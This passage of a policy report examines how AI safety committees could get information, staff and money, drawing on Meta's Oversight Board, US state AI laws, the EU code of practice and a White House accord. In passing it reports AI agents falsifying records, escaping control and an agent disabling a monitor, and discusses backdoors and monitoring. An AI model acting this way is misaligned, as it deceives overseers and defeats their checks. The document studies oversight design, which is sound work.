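| 2026 | $13 million | Reported funding cuts, with staff expecting more layoffs |

The two figures for 2024 come from different accounts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a single $30 million contribution that would fund operations through 2027. The annual figure comes from a Reuters story published by CNA, *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, which attributes it to a blog post by the Board. Both could be true if Meta pays in instalments. The layoffs that year are better established, at least as a plan. Quartz's *Meta's Oversight Board for controversial content is planning layoffs, report says* relayed a Washington Post report of them,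 and the Board later confirmed the budget cuts.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. The $13 million followed in May. If it is meant to cover 2028 alone, it is less than half the annual sum Reuters reported for the previous three years. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), citing the technology site Engadget, adds that the Board had received only half of the reduced money for 2028. Meta had promised the other half, but the trust can't protect it until it is paid.

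Platformer links the cuts to Meta's wish to save money for AI infrastructure. They also came a year after the Board publicly criticised Meta for "hastily" dismantling its US fact-checking, but nothing in these reports shows that Meta was retaliating. Still, a board negotiating for its survival has a reason to consider how the company will react to its next ruling. The Board has not stopped criticising Meta, and its co-chairs attacked the company's handling of elections in October 2026.

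The trust's limited purpose also makes it harder for the Board to find other income. Members want to advise AI companies, but Tolomia reports that this would require changes to the Board's legal documents and that Meta has not moved forward with it. An AI safety committee with a similar trust would still depend on the company to renew its funding, unlike an audit committee, which can set the amount its company must pay.

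### Questions to Meta

A panel of five members decides most cases. The members can read the disputed post, but they rely on Meta to tell them which rule its moderators applied, whether a person or a machine made the decision, and whether the user got special treatment. The Board also receives and stores its case files in Meta's software. According to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2022 transparency report*, the limits of that software forced staff to count that quarter's roughly 480,000 appeals by hand.

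The Board publishes how many of its questions Meta answers, which no AI safety committee is known to do.

| Decisions published in | Questions | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to June 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 | 14 |
| January to March 2022 | 62 | 53 (85%) | 8 | 1 |
| October to December 2022, individual cases | 101 | 90 (89%) | 6 | 5 |
| December 2022, opinion on cross-check | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 | 5 |

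The figures in the first row come from The National (2021). Half of the 14 refusals in that row are probably from the case on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook declined to answer seven of 46 questions in that case and answered two only in part, according to The Week's *Facebook declined to answer some of its own oversight board's questions*.

Meta has given several reasons for not answering the Board's questions. The Oversight Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* records that Meta cited security risks when it withheld its assessment of how it affects human rights in India. In a case about British drill music, a style of rap, Meta declined to share the requests it had received from London's Metropolitan Police. The Board delayed its decision in the case while it waited for the police to answer a freedom of information request. This was a sensible way around the refusal,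 but it works only when a public body has a copy of the document.

Meta may not have had the data to answer some of the Board's questions. It couldn't say what share of user reports it closed without review in sub-Saharan Africa, and it called another request "not technically feasible". These replies are hard to challenge from outside the company, but a committee with its own engineers inside could at least find out whether the data existed and how much work it would take to extract.

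An answer rate above 80 per cent covers only the questions the Board knew to ask, and it gives trivial questions the same weight as vital ones.

### The cross-check affair

Facebook's cross-check system gave certain prominent users an extra review before the company enforced its rules against them. Facebook didn't disclose the system when it asked the Board to rule on Trump's suspension, according to MediaPost's *Oversight Board Says Facebook Didn't Reveal Cross-Check System When Asking for Guidance*. This was a serious omission, because the Board was judging how Facebook had treated one of its most prominent users. When Facebook did describe the system, it said cross-check covered a "small number of decisions".

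In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had exempted millions of accounts belonging to celebrities, politicians and other prominent people from some of its internal checks. Some users were on a "whitelist" that spared their posts from enforcement altogether. The newspaper drew partly on disclosures by Frances Haugen, a Facebook whistleblower, according to The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half*.

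The Oversight Board's *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency* explains that the Board then asked Facebook to clarify what it had said earlier. On 21 October the Board concluded that the company had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Facebook had sometimes failed to provide relevant information and at other times had provided only part of it, according to the passage quoted in FOX 13 News' *Facebook Oversight Board criticizes company for not being ‘fully forthcoming’*. The Verge Today's *Facebook oversight board cross check moderation transparency report* (2021) reports that the Board called the omission in the Trump case "not acceptable" and objected to the phrase about a small number of decisions.

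By then the Board had a $130 million trust and had put at least 156 questions to the company, but it took a whistleblower and a newspaper to reveal how far cross-check reached. The Board had published its first decisions only that January, though, and was still hiring. More staff might have asked better questions about cross-check, but they would still have relied on the company for answers, whereas Haugen's disclosures didn't depend on anyone asking the right question.

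Meta became more forthcoming after the embarrassment. It promised the Board more information about the wider context of cases. It left 18 of the Board's questions unanswered for decisions published in the first nine months of 2021, but only one of 116 over the next six months. The improvement didn't fully last. In the last quarter of 2022 Meta didn't answer ten of 175 questions, though half of those concerned cross-check itself and may have been harder to answer.

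### What the Board learned by December 2022

Facebook asked the Board for an opinion on cross-check in late September 2021, after the press reports, and the Board published one in December 2022. In the meantime, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt complained that Meta's answers about famous users were unsatisfactory, according to The Star's *Meta oversight board left waiting for answers on celebrity rules* (2022). The Board sent Meta 74 questions, though it had asked no more than 29 for any of the five cases it decided that quarter. It also received 87 public comments and planned to consult researchers and former employees.

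In the opinion, the Board criticized Meta for appearing more concerned with not "provoking" important people and avoiding accusations of censorship than with balancing free speech and safety, according to GPB, an American public broadcaster. Among its 32 recommendations, the Board asked Meta to review the posts of users whose speech matters for human rights separately from those of its business partners, so that the two groups didn't compete for reviewers' time. It also asked Meta to let users appeal to the Board over cross-checked posts. Without that change, some of the most privileged posts on the platform could escape the Board's review.

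In its quarterly report, the Board acknowledged "some challenges in obtaining requested information" but said that Meta had "ultimately disclosed significant information". Meta did not fully answer 16 of the 74 questions. The report gives Meta's reasons for refusing questions in individual cases but not for the five it refused about cross-check. The Board also had to ask Meta to publish its criteria for putting people on the lists and basic figures on how the system worked. The opinion therefore helped outsiders understand the system much better, but it did not give them enough information to check whether a particular person belonged on a list.

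The recommendations did lead to changes, even though Meta was free to reject them. The Hill reports that by mid-2023 Meta had cut the list of exempt users by 55 per cent and cleared its backlog of posts awaiting review. The Board published these figures but presumably got them from Meta.

Cross-check came up again in October 2026, after Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said it "remains unclear" why cross-check had not covered the accounts. They may not have put formal questions to Meta yet, but nearly four years after its opinion, the Board apparently couldn't look up who was on the lists or why. The co-chairs also said Meta still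 had no public measures of how well its election enforcement worked, although the Board had asked for some after Brazil's 2022 election.

### Public posts and unreleased models

The Board usually reviews decisions Meta has already made about content people could see. Users who think Meta was wrong can appeal to the Board, and they did so about 558,000 times in 2024. Nobody outside an AI company can appeal against a decision about a model that is still in testing. The nearest equivalent would be complaints from the company's own staff, through a confidential route like the one audit committees must set up.

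The Board can also check some of Meta's claims from public posts. Meta had long restricted use of the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", when it referred to people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Board's data team found a 19.5 per cent rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The team used the Meta Content Library, a company database, so the check wasn't fully independent. But the Board has been able to confirm much less than Meta reports. Of the 317 recommendations in its 2024 report, the Board could confirm from published information that Meta had carried out 60 in full and 47 in part, about a third of the total. For another 47, Meta claimed that it had done the work or was already doing it, but didn't publish the evidence.

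An AI safety committee couldn't check an unreleased model that way. Much of its work would resemble the cross-check affair, in which the important facts were inside the company and nobody could have found them by collecting public posts.

The Board aims to decide a case within 90 days of announcing it, and its five decisions in late 2022 took 112 days on average. Meta can still restore a wrongly removed post after that long, although it may be too late if an election has passed. But 112 days would be far too long if customers were already using a dangerous model. The Board also has less power to get answers than OpenAI's committee, because Meta's original decision normally stands while the Board waits. The Board could rule against Meta whenever the company refused to answer, but that ruling would usually apply to only one post.

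An AI safety committee could easily adopt the Board's practice of getting the company to re-examine its decisions. In early 2022 the Board shortlisted 20 cases for possible review. Meta looked at them again, found that it had got 14 wrong, and reversed those decisions before the Board had ruled on any. The sample was small and the Board deliberately picks difficult cases, so 70 per cent isn't Meta's general error rate. An AI safety committee could sample incidents with low ratings, the kind that could slip past the board at Davis-Besse, and ask management to look at them again. The Board's list of cases comes from users' appeals, whereas an AI company would have to give the committee its list of incidents.

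## What AI laws, codes and the White House accord require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, but none of the three laws requires them to have a safety committee. Two documents that are not laws do call for one: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Neither document gives the committee the right to run a model, read raw incident records, question staff in private or set its own budget. Regulators and, in Illinois, an outside auditor have the strongest rights to information.

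### Who has to oversee safety

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires certain developers to publish a framework for managing AI risks and to report some safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the framework's contents in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, including the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows the framework. A company could comply with this item by describing an independent committee with ten engineers or by naming one vice-president.

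SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. If a company's framework promised its committee every incident record within a week and management withheld one, California's attorney general could seek a penalty, but the committee couldn't bring the case. The company could also drop the promise later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

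The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses nearly the same list in section 10(a), but also requires an outside auditor to assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior personnel to carry out its controls. An auditor could therefore report that a head of safety has a senior title but few staff. Because the clause is about senior personnel, however, an auditor might never check whether a committee of outsiders has any staff.

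New York's RAISE Act is similar on this point. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists governance frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports among the obligations common to California, New York and the EU.

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers a committee much more. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter covers responsibility inside the company. Under measure 8.1, a company can assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for everyone with such a responsibility, and lists people, money, computing power and access to information. Computing power is useful to include because three outsiders used about $400,000 of it in six days at OpenAI.

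But the code leaves the amounts to the company's management bodies. A committee that thinks its share is too small can only ask them for more. A general promise of access to information also doesn't entitle the committee to any particular log.

The code also binds only companies that choose to follow it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with article 55 of the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, and track, document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't mention a committee.

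### The White House accord and its board committee

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

Under the White House accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. It also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board is to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify (The Western Journal, *White House Releases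 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The committee's connection to the auditor is the best part of the accord. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with four evaluators to the accord, so the evaluators' reports should go to a board committee as well as executives.

"Receive reports" is still a weak phrase, because a company could give its committee a two-page summary of a 60-page audit and claim to have complied. The accord doesn't entitle members to see the underlying logs, meet privately with the auditor or test a model, and it doesn't mention a budget. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing.

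On 3 December 2026 the administration met the signatories to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

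That order is awkward because, unless a committee starts early, management will choose the auditor and agree the scope of the work before the committee has met. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, by contrast, the audit committee appoints the auditor and sets the fee. The companies also committed to the other three deadlines but only "aim" to meet the committee's. A company could easily fix the order by letting its committee confirm or replace the auditor in January.

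The accord's committee may also be a different body from the one that already reviews a company's models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the nonprofit. If OpenAI reads "the board of directors" to mean the company's board, the auditors' reports could go to the audit and risk committee, and the Safety and Security Committee would depend on its chair to pass on what he heard there. At Anthropic, the board's safety and risk committee fits the accord's wording, but the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust don't.

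A committee of directors would at least have the inspection rights Delaware law gives directors, so a determined director could ask for the logs behind an auditor's report. That won't help much if no one on the committee knows which logs to ask for.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), which quotes Trump's description of it as "morally binding". A company that lied about its compliance might still break state law. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and falsely claiming to have hired an auditor for cybersecurity controls could well violate that ban. A company that let its committee lapse and said nothing about it would probably face no legal consequences.

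### What an outside auditor may see in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, section 10(d) of its Act requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. No other text discussed here gives an outsider hired by the company such a clear legal right to its internal documents.

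The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. The Department of Energy narrowed the DNFSB's access by claiming the authority to make that kind of decision. The word "materials" is also vague. An auditor might argue that it has to run the model to check a company's claims about a dangerous capability, while the company replies that the test reports are enough. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The company may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which is reasonable for commercially sensitive material but makes comparing long logs slower.

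An audit under section 10 doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in sections 15 and 20. The auditor would see whether the company has a procedure for identifying serious incidents, but isn't expressly required to find out whether the company reported them all.

The auditor's report goes to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act doesn't require the company to send anything to the board or a committee. But the company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and five years after that, so a committee could ask for it during that time. The report must describe its methods and the information the auditor reviewed, which would help the committee see what the auditor didn't review.

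The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Management can still choose the auditor and hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. The Act doesn't prevent a company from giving that choice to its committee.

The penalties may not deter a large company from skipping the audit, and bad publicity would probably matter more to it. Under section 25, the penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to catch cherry-picked results costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped one in its first year might pay no more in penalties than the audit would have cost.

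A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. California dropped that requirement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither the final California law nor New York's requires an independent audit.

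In September 2026 California instead addressed the supply of auditors by passing SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Under section 8898.4(a)(3) of the Government Code, developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law on registering AI auditors passed the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

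These two laws could still be useful to a committee. A part-time member has no easy way to tell a competent AI evaluator from a poor one, and a state list would help. Developers also have a reason to commission audits voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from a model, section 8898.4(b) makes an audit that meets the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company that wants such evidence might let a committee choose the auditor, because that auditor would look more independent in court.

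### What companies must tell the state

Illinois requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. California's normal limit is 15 days. Large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed these assessments from SB 53's public disclosures and made the summaries confidential.

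Companies don't have to send any of these reports to a committee. But a committee that knows the law can ask for copies, and management would struggle to justify withholding from its own overseers what it can send to the state within three days. The drafts may be more useful than the final reports. Someone has to decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, so a member could learn about the borderline cases by asking for a list of the events the company decided not to report.

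Those cases could be most of the important ones, because the definition is narrow. In Illinois, unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, a term the Act limits to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". California's definition is essentially the same.

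The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so it could qualify only under the clause on deception. OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their records, and their test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 or so cases in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents would presumably not meet the definition. A committee that relied on copies of the reports to the state would see very few of these cases.

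Section 15(f) of the Illinois Act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so outsiders can't get them from the state. Anthropic's trustees, for example, would have to get them from the company. The state's annual report, due from January 2029, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

### Staff who raise concerns

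Whistleblower reports are a more promising source of information for a committee. Section 20(e) of the Illinois Act requires a large developer to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee an update every month. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

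A committee made up of directors, like the one in the accord, would therefore receive these reports without asking. At OpenAI they should also reach Zico Kolter, because the agreement with California gives him whatever the company's board regularly receives. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors and would have to rely on the board to tell them. Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code already contained an almost identical duty, although Davis Wright Tremaine treats the quarterly reports as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. The California duty has applied to companies covered by SB 53 since the start of 2026, and any director of a covered company who hasn't seen such a report could ask whether there were any.

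With quarterly reporting, if an engineer reports a faulty test in the first week of January, the directors might not learn of it until the end of March. The company could have released the model by then. Management also controls the investigation and writes the response that accompanies each report.

The law may not protect an engineer who calls a committee member directly. Section 20(a) covers disclosures to the state, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. A company director probably counts as a person with authority over her, but a committee member who isn't a director, such as Kolter or one of Anthropic's trustees, might not. Outside auditors aren't on the list. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures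 of violations, which may close some of these gaps.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to find a disabled monitor would have to rely on more general laws. California's lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, so an embedded evaluator who works as a contractor can't count on them. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's law contains no whistleblower provisions.

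### Which duties apply when

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws whose main duties are in force. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

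New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's Act takes effect on the same day, but its requirements to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. From 2027, large developers will also pay a share of the cost of administering the Illinois Act. This gives the state agency an assured source of money, which the Act does not provide for a company's committee.

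The accord doesn't displace any of these laws, because an agreement between a president and six companies isn't legislation. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order couldn't repeal them by itself. In late October 2026, Baker Botts wrote that the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. A federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

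Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to the state's. The accord wouldn't qualify as it stands because it doesn't require incident reports. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York would accept a federal substitute without an audit requirement. A federal law without audits could therefore relieve companies of some duties in those two states, while Illinois would still require an independent audit.

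| Instrument | Committee or named overseer | What that overseer may see | Staff and money | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required; the company describes its own governance | Directors receive staff reports quarterly | No provision | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; they set standards for auditors | No right of access | An assessed company may pay its auditor at market rates | Developers need not hire an auditor |
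| New York RAISE Act | None required; the company describes its own governance | No committee right | No provision | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None required; the auditor assesses the role of senior personnel | Directors receive staff reports quarterly; the auditor sees "reasonably necessary" materials | The company pays the auditor; nothing for a committee | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
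| EU code of practice | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Appropriate access to information, with no list of records | Appropriate people, money and computing power, in amounts the company decides | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord | An independent committee of the board | Reports from internal teams and outside auditors | The company hires the auditor; nothing for the committee | Voluntary and unenforceable; first meeting due by the end of January 2027 |

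## Writing the rights into a statute: access, staff and money

A legislator who wanted to give an AI safety committee rights to information, staff and money would have to write most of the clauses from scratch. The funding clause would be easy because it could follow Rule 10A-3, which lets a listed company's audit committee decide what the company must pay. The access clause would be harder, because a right to information can fail if it has no deadline or if the organization being overseen decides what its overseer needs, as the Department of Energy did with Order 140.1. The clause has to settle what triggers the right, how long the company has to respond, who rules on a refusal, what happens to the model until that ruling, and what the company loses if it withholds information.

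The terms in the table are illustrative. They assume a major release roughly every 110 days, the interval that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives for frontier developers.

| What the committee gets | Trigger | Deadline | During a dispute | Penalty for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models: supervised tests of the planned version, earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version | A planned release, or internal use of a model more capable than those already in use | 20 business days before the decision, plus 3 for the final version | No release and no wider internal use | The wait continues, with a daily fine |
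| Evaluation data: scores and transcripts from every run, including abandoned ones | The end of a run | 2 business days, without a request | The committee may treat the test as failed | The company repeats the test under supervision |
| Incident records: every record, whatever its severity rating, and the logs behind it | The opening of a record | Immediately for the record, 1 business day for the logs | The affected test or product stays paused, and the company preserves the records | A daily fine, and personal liability for an executive who certifies an incomplete list |
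| Staff: private interviews with any employee or contractor | A request from the committee or the employee | 2 business days | The company can't discipline the employee over the matter | A fine, and compensation for any retaliation |

The 20 business days match what the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in that time that the evaluators test a different version from the one customers get. The three extra days let the committee repeat its most important tests on the final version.

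Internal use also has to trigger the right to access a model, because the Hugging Face attack mostly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A statute could let a company lock such a model away, as OpenAI did, but require it to be able to restore the model for supervised tests.

A company should have to send the committee its evaluation data without being asked, but it could still leave out an embarrassing run by calling it "debugging". The statute should therefore define evaluations to include any run that scored a model on a dangerous ability or on its conduct, whatever the engineers called it.

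The committee itself has to choose which staff it meets. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Written answers are probably the easiest of these for management to polish, because somebody writes them after seeing the question. An employee in a private interview has less time to prepare and can mention things the committee didn't think to ask about.

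A single referee, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, could rule on refusals under all four clauses. The state could appoint the referee for a fixed term. The company would have to list each item it withheld and give a reason, and the referee would have three business days to decide. Brundage and colleagues likewise want quick, independent mediation so that access disputes don't delay an audit. The referee, not the company, would also decide whether a request concerned safety.

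A committee could abuse these clauses too, by asking for more records to delay any launch it disliked. Each delay should end five business days after the company delivers the records, unless the committee votes to stop the release. The company should be free to install a security fix at any time.

Making a company wait matters more than fining it, because a company that can't release its new model until it hands over a file will usually hand it over. Anthropic's revenue from April to June 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The $1 million that Illinois can fine a company the first time it skips its audit is about 11 minutes of that revenue. A fine of 1 per cent of daily revenue would add about $1.3 million for every day of delay.

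### One request under two wordings

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday 22 March. On 1 March its committee wants the model's incident records since the start of the year. Staff gave nine of the 240 records the top severity rating. One of the low-rated records, filed as a network fault, describes an agent that switched off a monitor for 40 minutes.

A weak statute might require the company to "provide information reasonably requested by the committee." When the committee requests 240 records, the company's lawyers reply on 5 March that the number is unreasonable and ask it to narrow the request. The committee then asks for the records relevant to safety, which leaves management to decide which ones are relevant. On 17 March the committee receives a summary of the nine top-rated incidents. When a member asks about the rest, the lawyers answer that such a large request is unreasonable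 with three working days left before a launch.

Nobody has lied, and a court might find every step defensible. The company releases the model on 22 March. If the committee has a veto, it could have delayed the launch, but only over records whose contents it couldn't describe.

A strong statute might read: "The committee and its staff shall have direct access to every incident record from the moment anyone opens it. The committee decides which records it needs. The company may withhold an item only on a ground listed in this Act, and shall not release the model until the referee has ruled and the committee has had five business days to read the item."

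Under this wording the committee doesn't need to make a request. One of its analysts starts on the 240 records on 1 March. Reading them all would take 40 hours at ten minutes each, but she reaches the strange network fault on Wednesday and asks for the logs. On Thursday the company hands them over but withholds a discussion between the engineers and a lawyer. The referee rules by Tuesday 9 March that the lawyer's advice is confidential but the engineers' description of what the agent did is not. The committee has until 16 March to read that description and interview the engineers. If the fault turns out to be harmless, the company can still launch on time.

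The strong wording works only because the committee has an analyst. Without one, five part-time members with the same access would probably have opened only the nine top-rated records.

### Tests on the weights without a copy

In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that evaluators who can only query a model will miss too much. Charnock and colleagues, who include one of that paper's authors, report that query-only methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, was more cautious, partly because queries avoid some of the risks of deeper access. It did not settle when an auditor needs more than queries.

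Charnock and colleagues have since suggested that queries may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for grey-box access. They also suggest that white-box access might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the results. A committee that can stop a release is nearly always in that position, so it has a good claim to white-box access.

The committee can have that access without holding a copy of the weights. The company would load the model onto separate machines in its own data centre, and the committee's evaluators would work on it through a controlled interface. They could send inputs, read the model's internal activity and fine-tune a temporary copy, but they couldn't download the weights. A security officer would check that any files leaving the system contained only results. The evaluators' accounts would expire when the tests ended, and the company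 would delete the altered copies but keep the logs. Finally, the evaluators would compare the tested model's behaviour with that of the product on sale, to check that the company hadn't given them a different model.

The security check is necessary because evaluators could steal some secrets without downloading anything. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design, and that white-box access might let someone reconstruct its weights. Limiting how much data can leave makes such theft harder. An alarm for unusual query patterns would also help, provided it didn't show the company's engineers what the evaluators were testing.

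Keeping the tests secret from the company is harder, because the company owns the machines. If its engineers can see the questions, they can train the next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues would require a test environment that prevents the company from observing or influencing the tests. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, might eventually provide this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software for such tests on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

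Until enclaves work for large models, a committee would have to rely on rules and people. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", who see a rival's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could likewise assign a few administrators to run the test machines and bar them from discussing the tests with the engineers who train its models. The committee's staff would keep the access logs, so they could see whether anyone else had looked at the tests.

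Anthropic has already accepted something close to this with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story with more detail than NPR's report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

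METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for white-box tests, because evaluators who study a model's internal activity need to know roughly how its parts fit together. A statute could let the committee's evaluators see the architecture on the company's premises but forbid them to take notes away.

### Four ways to pay

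If management sets the committee's budget each year, it can punish the committee for an unwelcome report by cutting its funding, without citing the report as the reason. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company could use its funding as leverage over a board's decisions, and they preferred indirect funding through an arrangement such as the Oversight Board's trust.

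An endowment, which pays for the committee out of investment income, would avoid the renewals that made the Oversight Board depend on Meta. But a committee that needed $24 million a year and drew 4 per cent of the endowment annually would need $600 million at the start. The right amount would also be hard to choose, because testing a model in five years' time could cost several times what it does now, or much less if AI systems do most of the work.

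The amount is easier to adjust if the committee sets it, as an audit committee does. But a finance department can still slow an inquiry by disputing every invoice. Payment a year in advance would mostly solve this, and the referee could rule on spending that looked extravagant.

Under a levy, a public body would collect money from all developers above a certain size and pass it on to their committees. A company then couldn't withhold its committee's funding after a critical report. Schuett and colleagues thought state funding implausible in 2023, but Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its AI law from 2027, so a levy no longer seems implausible. Brundage and colleagues list levies and payment by insurers among several possible replacements for payment by the audited company. They found little evidence on how well any of them works and did not recommend one.

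A levy could also help fund oversight of small developers whose own payments would not cover it. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with $500 million a year would pay $500,000, enough for roughly one audit at the lowest level. Anthropic would pay about $33 million, assuming its annual revenue is twice its revenue for the first half of 2026. A shared fund could spend some of the larger company's money on engineers who also worked for the smaller company's committee. The danger is that a government wanting less oversight could cut the fund or leave it unspent.

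The best arrangement would probably let the committee set its own budget, have a public body collect the money in advance, and fix a statutory minimum that neither the company nor the government could reduce. Donations could supplement this funding but not replace it, because a legislature can't order a foundation to keep giving.

### What a committee might cost

The budget below is for a committee at one large developer that releases three major models a year. The salaries are assumptions and include benefits and overheads.

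| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 10 people at $1 million | $10 million |
| Other staff | 5 lawyers, investigators and administrators at $400,000 | $2 million |
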